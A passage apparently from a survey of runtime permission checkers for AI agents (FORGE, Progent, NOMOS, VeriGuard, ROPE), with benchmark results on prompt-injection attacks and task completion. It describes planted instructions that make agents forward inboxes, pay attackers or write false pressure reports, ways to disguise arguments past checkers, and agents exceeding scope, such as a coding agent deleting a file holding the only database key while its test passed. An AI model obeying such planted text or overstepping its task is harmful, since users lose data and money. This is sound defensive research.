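HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". FORGE has four facts: the price list is sensitive, the archive depends on the price list, the link depends on the archive, and the link goes outside the company. The first rule marks the price list as secret. The second rule passes the mark to the archive and, applied again, to the link. The last rule blocks the link. Because the second rule refers to itself, it works over any number of steps, so renaming the archive or copying it twice doesn't change the result.

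The rule in the paper blocks an action only if untrusted input also influenced it. This lets an employee deliberately send a confidential file to an outsider, but blocks the same message if a stranger's text may have prompted it. The rule would not stop the lamps archive, because only a careless request caused it. The shop has to choose between the two rules, and FORGE will enforce either one.

### What the history costs

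Anything in a model's context may affect its next output, and nobody can reliably tell which parts did. FORGE's graph therefore connects each model output to every message the model received. After the assistant reads the price list, FORGE treats every later link in that conversation as carrying the secret, even a link to photographs of the shop. Unnecessary connections cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing one could let a secret out.

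Palumbo and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In these runs, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injected text. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict policy refused every consequential call once untrusted text had entered the context. It reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. A finer policy checked where each argument came from, so the agent could still email an address that the user had typed. The agent then completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The finer policy therefore avoided most of the strict policy's loss in completed tasks, although the completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE.

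FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, but only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the policy describe events correctly. For example, FORGE doesn't detect an agent's code opening a raw network connection. It also can't correct a policy that permits the wrong thing.

FORGE's facts are also strictly true or false, so if a classifier gives a 70% probability that a document contains personal data, someone has to choose a cut-off before FORGE can use that output. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also applies Datalog rules to an agent's record, but it starts from a probability for each basic fact and carries the probabilities through the rules. The result can reflect uncertainty, but a company still needs a threshold for refusing the action.

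### Refusals and finished tasks

Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on τ²-bench, the customer service test, with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, four times each. All the agents had the written policy in their prompt, and one group also had FORGE enforcing a Datalog version of it. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop.

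The gain from FORGE varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks in which FORGE refused something. For the 33 airline task-model pairs with at least one refusal, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. For the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%.

Schneider's theorem gives no reason to expect this improvement, because a monitor that stops actions can't make an agent finish its work. FORGE returns an explanation with each refusal, which the agent can use to try something else. In 52 of the 68 airline trials with a refusal, the agent went on to complete the task. The improvement depended on the models, since a weaker one might repeat the refused call.

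FORGE can also block a risky step until the agent has completed a necessary one. In one trial, the policy blocked a coding assistant from publishing code until a security scanner had passed every recent edit. The monitor can't make the scan happen, but it can enforce "no publishing before a scan" because that is a safety property. When FORGE blocked an unscanned change, the assistant ran the scanner, which found a flaw, and then repaired the code.

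The benchmark misses some of what a history-based checker adds, because it mostly scores the final state of the records. In 17 of the shop trials without FORGE, agents violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity. The benchmark gave full marks to 13 of those trials.

### A machine-checked definition of a leak

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that replies to meeting requests has to reveal something about the user's calendar, which noninterference would count as a leak. Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan behind the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker who can use it to tell two possible secrets apart could also do so with the reference agent.

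Under this definition, it is not a leak if an injected email makes the assistant send the calendar, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same information. Adding a password reset code would be a leak, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

The main result, the fence theorem, covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol proves that if each injected instruction makes a single call, any such agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever text the attacker writes. He checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical step. Claude Code helped to write the proofs, but their correctness depends on Isabelle's check and on whether the definitions describe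 real agents.

The theorem applies only to a system that meets seven assumptions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refusal has no effect that the attacker can see.
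- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps, including their timing.
- A new session clears everything that the model kept from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to sources that the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers fails this test.

The proof doesn't cover the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses every call, because such an agent has no fixed plan to compare it with. It also doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, so a fraudulent refund at the Berlin shop would not count as a violation. And the basic definition can accept a large leak if the task itself allows a small one. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so the definition also accepts an injected message that makes the agent reveal the whole PIN. Dongol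 gives a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence theorem holds for that version too.

The smaller proofs show designers how much details matter. Withdrawing the sending tool after the agent has read an untrusted email is too late, since the model may act on the email before the tool disappears. If the user approves the use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn something. Under FORGE's airline policy, which has the looser kind of approval, a customer's confirmation anywhere in the relevant conversation counts, even if it was about a different reservation.

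### Whether a checker needs to predict the agent

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to argue that permissions set in advance are bound to fail. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this question for every program.

An agent could be instructed to simulate a program and delete all files if the program finishes. A perfect verifier would have to predict, before the agent runs, whether it will ever attempt the deletion, which requires determining whether the program finishes. No such verifier can exist for all agents, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

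The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the proof concerns what an agent will propose rather than what the executor will run. If a checker in front of the executor has a rule that forbids deleting all files, the deletion won't run, even though nobody can compute whether the agent will ever propose it. The checker only compares the name of each call with a rule when the call arrives. Evaluating the rule must always produce an answer, which is one reason Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog, whose evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts.

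The theorem also rules out only a checker that answers yes or no correctly for every possible agent. Many agents are easy to judge, such as one with no tool for deleting files. Limits on a tool can cap risk without anyone predicting what the agent will do. If the refund tool pays at most 200 euros per refund and makes at most 50 refunds a day, the shop can't lose more than 10,000 euros a day through it. Shi and colleagues themselves propose dividing a trust score by a risk score for each action and refusing the action if the result is too low, but someone would have to estimate those risks beforehand.

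Their better objection to checking one step at a time is that listing the files in a directory looks harmless but may prepare for deleting them. The checker doesn't need to foresee the deletion, because it will judge that call too. When the damage comes from a combination of permitted calls, as with the lamps archive, the checker needs a record of past calls but still doesn't need to predict later ones.

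Part of the objection still holds. An assistant with permission to read email makes the same call to read the inbox whether it is summarising meeting notes or looking for password reset links. If the policy permits everything the assistant does next, no monitor will flag a violation. This is a limit on what the policy can express about purpose, and it exists regardless of any theorem about halting.

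### The arithmetic of layers

Since any one check can fail, designers often add another. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they share a flaw, such as relying on the same wrong entry in the staff directory, they may miss exactly the same actions, and the combined miss rate would stay at 5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the combined rate to about 0.73%, nearly three times the independent figure.

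Palumbo and colleagues tested three defences on AgentDojo with and without repeating the user's request, which allows a rough comparison. On its own, repeating the request reduced the rate of successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%, which is 56% of the original rate. If it worked independently of the other defences, adding it to each of them should also reduce successful attacks to 56% of the rate with that defence alone.

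| Defence | Attack success alone | Attack success with repeated request | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the permitted tools in advance | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Only the finer policy's result matches the prediction to within the variation between runs. Repeating the request helped less than predicted when the model picked the tools in advance, and slightly more than predicted under the strict policy. The attacks also followed a fixed template. An attacker who knows both layers will look for an input that defeats them together, so a rate measured on fixed attacks can't show that the layers fail independently against that attacker. Independence is especially doubtful for two checkers built on the same language model, because one piece of text may mislead both.

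Adding layers also increases the share of legitimate actions that are wrongly blocked. If three layers each wrongly block 3% of legitimate actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%. The total would be 3% if all three blocked the same actions, and 9% if no two blocked the same one. If a task needs ten legitimate actions, and errors are also independent from one action to the next, the agent has a 40% chance of getting all ten through three layers, compared with 74% for a single layer.

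## Experiments on translation, from requests to actions and from written policy to rules

The soundness condition takes the action description and the set of authorised effects as given, but both are translated from ordinary language. The translator writes the description from a request, and a person or another model writes the rules from a policy document. Either translation can go wrong without an attack, and even a checker that works perfectly will then approve the wrong call or enforce the wrong rule.

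### Requests that leave something out

If the Berlin employee types "Refund Ms Weber for the lamp" and Ms Weber has bought two lamps, the request is ambiguous about the order and omits the amount. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete requests, treats ambiguous and missing information as separate conditions and compares each with runs where the same agent has full details. The two problems need different safeguards. Software can refuse a call with no amount, unless the model has guessed one. But an ambiguous request produces a complete, valid call for one of the lamps, and nothing in the call shows that the model had to choose.

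An agent can also find the right object but do more than the task requires. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies vague instructions for managing servers and deployments. It scores each run with code that has separate flags for "wrong target", meaning the agent acted on something other than the intended object, and "overscope", meaning it went beyond the minimum the task required. An agent overscopes, for example, if it deletes the correct item with a command broad enough to delete others.

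*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks for a clean-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the live system's database address and access key. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five, and the test's success check still passed because the rubbish was gone.

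Deciding when an agent has done too much takes judgement. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) labels an outcome as unintended only if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have finished without it, and it breaks a normal expectation of safety or context. For example, a task may require making a script executable, but it usually doesn't require letting every account on the machine rewrite that script.

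The clearest measurement comes second-hand, from the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). It describes a benchmark of 500 harmless, properly authorised tasks, which researchers ran about 7,500 times across four agent products and six models. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to touch, and in 17.1% when the prompt didn't. The survey suggests that the agent follows the stated scope and doesn't infer limits from the task. The figures are at least strong evidence that stating the scope mattered, and everyday requests rarely state it.

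On the same benchmark, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took far fewer unrequested actions than products that carry on by default. But *AM-Bench* points out that the benefit of asking depends on how much the missing details would have improved the runs in which the agent asks. An agent that asks about tasks it would have got right anyway interrupts the user without improving the result.

Most of these errors stay within the person's rights, so an ordinary permission checker lets them through. The checker could catch them only if the permissions were narrower and specific to the request.

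### Permissions derived from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write such permissions for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy model therefore proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

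The policy model reads untrusted text when it proposes updates, so an attacker might persuade it to add a rule for sending email. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would refuse. If not, Progent applies the update automatically. If so, the update is an expansion and needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. The solver check prevents this from happening without approval, but it doesn't resolve the paper's other objection, that the guarantees depend on correct and complete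 policies.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set it to approve every policy expansion in these runs, to imitate a careless user. The solver check therefore blocked nothing, so the result shows how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The rate was 2.5% with the first policy and no updates, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was small.

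A request can only yield a precise permission if it contains the details. "Refund 120 euros on order ORD-58213" fixes the amount and the order. "Pay the bill, like last month" contains no account number, so a policy written from those words can allow a payment but can't say to whom:

```
allow send_money when recipient = (anything)
```

The attacker's account satisfies this rule. Updating the rule after the agent has read the bill may not help, because the attacker may have altered the bill. Under Progent's definition, changing "anything" to the attacker's account would count as a narrowing, which needs no approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows more than the task needs.

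The missing information may exist elsewhere, such as in a company's payment policy. The policy might let staff pay only accounts that the customer has named or paid before, which would cover last month's bill however the customer words the request. But someone then has to turn the policy document into rules.

### Compiling a policy document

*NOMOS* does this in four passes, only one of which uses a language model.

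1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It must choose the condition from a list that people prepared, with 34 entries for three areas of customer service. In an earlier version the model wrote rules freely, and some came out reversed, so that they blocked what the policy allowed. NOMOS runs this pass five times.
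3. **Resolve.** Code tests whether each candidate could work at all. It uses the definitions of the tools and two prepared tables, which list the tools that can clear each condition and the arguments that each condition reads. NOMOS then merges duplicates and drops candidates that only a minority of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialise.** Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

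The finished checker compares each call with the rules without using a model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed. A user's confirmation covers one attempt, so if a booking fails because of a formatting error, the agent has to ask again before it retries.

The third pass was essential. The shop policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up the user ID, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could get past authentication. Resolve found both tools in its table of tools that clear the condition, removed them from the rule and kept the rest.

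Structural defects of this kind affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the shop candidates.

| Defect | Airline, 79 candidates | Shop, 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
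| Rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

Most of the sound candidates from the five runs were duplicates, and the compiler ended up with ten airline rules and five shop rules. When *NOMOS* repeated the compilation on a separate set of candidates with all checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function. A larger model made similar mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer authenticated, but the system had no authentication tool.

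These checks show that a rule can run, but they don't compare its meaning with the document. A phone company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced the opposite rule, which prohibited sending a request while a bill was overdue, and that rule passed every structural test. NOMOS detected the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

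Replay is less useful for a rule that is wrong only occasionally. Under the airline policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but those passengers can upgrade their cabin. The same tool handles both changes, so the compiled rule, which blocks that tool for basic economy, also blocks the permitted upgrades. Replay didn't flag this rule, and the checker enforced it in the main experiment.

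### What the fall in violations means

The main experiment measured how often calls that changed records broke the written policy. *NOMOS* checked for violations using separate hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 shop rules, so that the compiler was not graded against its own rules. The last column below shows the number of calls that ran minus the number of violations.

| Setting | Runs | State-changing calls that ran | Violations | Rate | Calls without a violation |
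|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no checker | 250 | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline, NOMOS | 250 | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Shop, no checker | 456 | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Shop, NOMOS | 456 | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

Airline calls fell by two-thirds, from 353 to 116, because the checker refused 226 attempts and the table counts only calls that ran. The number of runs is the same, so counts are a better guide than the two airline percentages, which are based on very different sets of calls. An agent that had almost stopped acting could also have a low violation rate. Violations fell from 234 to 3, while calls without a violation fell only from 119 to 113. These may not be the same calls, but judging by the totals, the checker seems to have mainly prevented violations. In the shop, calls without a violation increased.

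Results from a second model show why task success alone isn't enough to judge NOMOS. With Llama 3.3 as the airline agent, NOMOS reduced executed calls from 413 to 28, yet task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. At most 28 runs can have contained an executed change, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. Evidently, an agent can pass many of the benchmark's airline tasks by leaving the records alone. Those passes are legitimate, because a good agent should refuse a forbidden cancellation, but they don't show that the agent can still make the changes customers are entitled to.

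The violation rate also depends on how one reads the policy. The airline requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says yes once, the hand-written rules accept the first change and count the other two as violations. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the airline violation rate without a checker is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. With NOMOS, it is 2.6% on either reading.

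To audit the hand-written rules, *NOMOS* had another language model judge 159 of the calls against the same clauses. The model and the rules disagreed on 77. A check of the records showed that the model had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules had missed a violation in 3. Another 43 depended on how to interpret the policy, and one remained unresolved.

The three misses revealed that both the compiled and the hand-written rules lacked two clauses of the shop's policy, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding these clauses to the hand-written rules raised the shop's measured violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%. If both rule sets omit a clause, violations of it go uncounted. Both sets also contained the mistake about cabin upgrades, so some permitted upgrades were counted as violations.

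### Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks

NOMOS's developers also ran their system against Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both used the same open model, Gemma 4, as the agent.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent, all on requests that didn't name the recipient's account. Nine were on the request "pay the bill, like last month", three on a request to pay the bill in a named file, and four on refund requests such as "send them the difference". Under its policy, NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, and it refused every payment to the attacker's account.

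The same rule refused a legitimate payment. The user asked the agent to pay `bill-december-2023.txt`, and the correct account number appeared only in that file, alongside the attacker's. The rule could not distinguish the two numbers, so NOMOS refused payments to both, which stopped the attack but left the bill unpaid.

The loss of utility grows when an assistant's job is to act on what it reads. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS reduced attack success from 70.5% to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In a typical request, the user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague linked to, without giving its address.

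In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, planted instructions still led the agent to move money. It made a payment that the attacker had requested but sent it to someone already in the transaction history. The rule permits such payments, and the 0.0% doesn't include them because AgentDojo doesn't count an attack as successful if the money doesn't reach the attacker.

The test conditions favored NOMOS. Its developers ran both systems. They also wrote the banking policy, because AgentDojo has none, and revised it once after seeing it obstruct ordinary tasks. Progent generated its policies with Gemma 4, whereas its own developers had used GPT-4o. With only 16 tasks, the 8.3-point difference in benign utility between the two systems could be due to chance. NOMOS's developers have published the rules but not the code. The explanation for Progent's failures is more convincing than the exact percentages,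 because it follows from the information missing from each request.

### Solvers and proofs

Other researchers use heavier mathematical tools to check compiled rules. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write two things from a safety request, a policy function in Python and a contract that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the code and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove this statement:

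```
{ precondition }  policy code  { postcondition }
```

A successful proof means that if the precondition is true when the code starts, the postcondition will be true when it finishes. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample and the model tries again.

Suppose the Berlin shop's policy reads, "Staff may refund a customer up to 200 euros a month", and the model writes:

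```
contract:  if the answer is "allow", then amount <= 200
code:      return "allow" if amount <= 200 else "refuse"
```

The code satisfies the contract, and a verifier can prove this for every possible amount. However, the model left out the words "a month" when it wrote the contract, so an employee can make four refunds of 150 euros to the same customer in a week, 600 euros in total, and the checker will approve each one. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the code matches the contract. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, whose guarantee depends on a user confirming that the generated constraints express what the user meant.

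The proof also doesn't cover whether the inputs are correct. While VeriGuard runs, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the values that the policy function needs. If it reads 1,200 euros as 120, the proven code applies the policy correctly, but to 120 euros.

VeriGuard's results don't isolate the benefit of the proofs. On the Agent Security Bench test, it reduced attack success to 0.0%, but so did a language model that judged whether each action complied. VeriGuard completed more tasks than that judge, with average task success of 63.3% against 40.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added its components one at a time, attack success reached 0% before they added the formal proof. On a test of website permissions with GPT-4o, about 9% of VeriGuard's refusals blocked something the rules allowed.

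*interwhen* (2026) has the same gap between the document and the proof. A language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean and proves that the checker matches the specification. *Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan before any of it runs, not just single calls, to show that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible route through it obeys the policy. These guarantees are valuable if the formal policy is right.

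In Winston and colleagues' method, as *NOMOS* describes it, a person guides a language model in turning the policy into logical constraints, and a solver then tests every call against them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses models and automatic checks to criticise and revise rules in Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for a sequence of calls on which compliance checks conflict with a separate formal model of what the tools can do. This can reveal a mistake in one of them, but not a misreading common to both.

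A simple checker may be unable to enforce a rule even when the rule faithfully reflects the written policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divided τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 of them (67.4%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A checker that sees only a call's arguments can't enforce those 29, even if its code is proved correct.

Tests written from the original document address the gap more directly, because their writer works out the right answer without looking at the generated rule. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In the shop, a test with two 150-euro refunds in the same month would expose the missing words. These tests cover only the cases their writer thinks of, so they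 work best alongside structural checks and proofs.

### Rules that disappear from the context

A correctly translated rule can still get lost if it exists only in the model's context. Before each step, the agent's software assembles a limited amount of text for the model. When a conversation grows too long, the software may cut old messages or replace them with a summary. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studies what happens to rules in this process. He gives the example of an agent that must not delete release files unless a certain verification succeeds, and distinguishes three failures:

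- **Eviction:** the software cuts the message with the rule, and the model never sees it.
- **Weakening:** a summary changes the rule so that it permits more, for instance by turning "unless verification succeeds" into "after checking where possible".
- **Misbinding:** the words survive but now apply to something else, such as last month's release instead of this one.

Long test logs and routine messages can fill the space, so the problem can occur without an attacker. An outsider could also cause it deliberately by submitting a very long document.

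Santos-Grueiro first tested five artificial agent set-ups. When all the text fitted, every rule stayed intact. Cutting old text or summarising it lost or damaged rules in 7 of 10 cases with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. The set-ups' own methods of assembling text failed in 3 of 10 moderate cases and 4 of 10 severe ones.

He then replayed real records from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, with artificially tight limits. Rules in the protected part of the prompt survived at every limit he tested. When he placed the same rules in the ordinary task history, the software dropped them, weakened them or kept them only by exceeding the limit. The original records had not overflowed, so the experiment shows where rules are vulnerable but not how often agents lose them in practice. Misbinding had the weakest evidence of the three.

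Losing a rule didn't necessarily lead to a forbidden action either. In a stricter test that kept the model, tools and method of assembly fixed, the agent proposed no unsafe actions in 90 trials. A model may avoid deleting release files for reasons other than the rule, and a small test can miss rare failures.

The simplest fix is to insert the exact text of every active rule before each step, after checking that all of it fits, and to stop if it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro says any more complicated design has to beat this one. He also recommends enforcing structured rules when the agent tries to act, so that a refund limit still applies after the model's copy has disappeared. Code can't enforce some rules, so keeping those in the prompt matters more.

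## Attack experiments on permission checkers

Even a correctly translated rule must withstand attackers who try to get around it. Researchers have tested this mainly with planted instructions.

### Four checkers on the same tasks

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four checkers on 13 tasks. Their agent has 12 tools for handling email, files, databases and the settings of industrial equipment. From weakest to strongest, the checkers are:

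- **Tool allow-list:** the checker passes any call to a tool that the task needs. If the task involves sending an email, the agent may email anyone.
- **Naive argument checks:** the checker also examines the values in the call, but an unusual way of writing a forbidden value can get past it.
- **Hardened argument checks:** the checker examines the values with code written to resist such disguises.
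- **Task-bound capabilities:** the checker permits only the particular actions that the user's request authorises, such as one email to one address. A confidentiality rule also restricts what the agent may send out after reading confidential data.

For the first test, which needed no language model, the researchers collected 33 ways of writing a harmful call. Each would have had an unauthorised effect if it ran. The four checkers admitted 27, 18, 6 and 1 of them. Many of these calls cause an interpretation mismatch between the checker and the tool. For example, a checker may find an approved address inside a longer string, while the mail tool delivers to a different address.

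In the second test, two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, performed the tasks with planted instructions. Each model ran 156 attack episodes with each checker.

| Checker | Harmful calls admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
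| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strongest checker in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger model in 84%, but the checker stopped nearly all of these calls.

The naive and hardened checks did about equally well with real models because the planted instructions were fixed, and nobody varied how the values were written. In a simulation where the attacker tried variants over up to 25 attempts, 84.6% of attacks beat the naive checks and 30.8% beat the hardened ones. Testing only with fixed attacks would therefore have missed the benefit of hardening the checks.

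The strongest checker didn't make the agent less useful. The larger model completed 99% of its 78 harmless episodes with or without the checker, and the smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with it. The smaller model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of harmless episodes when it ran without a checker, and the strongest checker blocked such calls.

The strongest checker did well partly because its list of permitted actions is the same one that the scoring code uses to decide whether an action was unauthorised. A real company would have to write that list without a correct version to copy. In a simulation where each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average harm from a fully compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

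### Simulated attackers and real models

In the simulations, a formula determines whether the model obeys a planted instruction. It is based on the assumption that three defences aimed at the model weaken as the attacker keeps trying: a warning in the prompt, marks around untrusted text, and a detector that looks for attacks. Under this assumption, every combination of these defences failed in every campaign of up to 25 attempts.

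The larger model's results contradicted the simulation's assumption. With marked text and a detector (the same model prompted to classify text), none of its 156 attack episodes succeeded, and the estimated success rate for ten attempts on each task was also zero. The ten-attempt estimate for the smaller model was 38%. Results with the warning alone were closer to the assumption, with estimates of 91% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger.

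Aljumaily and colleagues tried six levels of attack wording on the smaller model, and the levels they had assumed were stronger did not always work better. The third level worked in 50% of trials and the fourth in only 4%.

These results don't show that the detector is secure, because the attacks were fixed and not tailored to it. The simulated results for the checkers depend less on these assumptions, since a checker makes the same decision about a given call no matter which model proposed it.

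### Harm that the rules permit

All 14 attacks that got past the strongest checker in tests with real models came from one task. In that task, the agent is allowed to write a status report about equipment pressure, and the planted text tells it to write a false one. The user authorised both the tool and the file, so better checks on them would not stop this attack. The larger model wrote the false report in all 12 of the task's attack episodes and the smaller model in 2, so the damage depended on how readily the model followed the planted instruction.

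The true number may be higher. The scoring code looks for the attacker's exact phrase, so it misses a false report in other words.

In the simulations, a fully compromised model achieved something unauthorised in 23.1% of episodes with this checker in place, with an average harm of 0.69 out of 10. The harm figure is low because severity scores depend mostly on the tool used, not the content. Writing a file scores 3 regardless of its contents, while changing an equipment setting scores 9. But a false report that the pressure is normal could do as much damage as a wrong setting, because an operator who reads it may not act on a real danger.

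Ordinary code could prevent some of this harm by copying the figures from the instrument's record, so that the model writes only the commentary. For content that can't be checked with rules, Aljumaily and colleagues recommend human review, but they tested it only with simulated reviewers.

### ROPE's rules on where a value came from

Task-bound capabilities work well when the request contains the values the agent will need, but many requests don't. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) specifies which sources may supply a value, so nobody has to know the value in advance.

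Before deployment, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with its sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Each argument gets a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router adjusts the rules to suit it. The router reads the request, the user's account details and the list of arguments, but nothing that the agent retrieves later. A rule can accept values from these sources:

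- the request itself and the user's own identity
- content from a sender whom the user named, if the platform has authenticated that sender
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as the order numbers in a purchase history

A rule can also fix an exact value, forbid an action unless the user named its target, or leave an argument free, as with the body of an email. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code applies the rules. For arguments with a source rule, the test is:

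```
Accepted(rule) = { v : v appears whole in a text from a source
                       that the rule accepts }

pass  ⟺  value(p) ∈ Accepted(rule(p))   for each such argument p
```

The word "whole" stops an attacker from using part of a longer trusted name. If an argument is a list, every item has to pass.

Suppose the Berlin employee types, "Pay the deposit that anna@lumen.example asks for in her email." The router lists Anna's address as a source for the account number. The checker then accepts a number from the body of her authenticated email but rejects one from a stranger's email signed "Anna", because the platform recorded a different sender. It would also accept a fraudulent number sent by a criminal who has taken over Anna's mailbox.

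Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach an argument that has a source rule. Rewording the planted text can't change the decision about a given value, because the code compares values and never interprets instructions. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that the developers' list is complete and that the user's records stay free of untrusted values.

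The agent itself can break the last assumption. If it saves an attacker's account number in the payment history, a later task may treat that number as trusted. ROPE therefore requires any value that the agent writes into a trusted field to pass a rule at least as strict as the rules for its later uses. NOMOS's banking policy, which accepts accounts from the transaction history, also relies on that history staying free of attackers' account numbers.

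### ROPE's results and remaining failures

The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks in code hosting, shopping and daily life. Many require the agent to find values or instructions in outside material. The benchmark has 560 pairings of a task with an attack.

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
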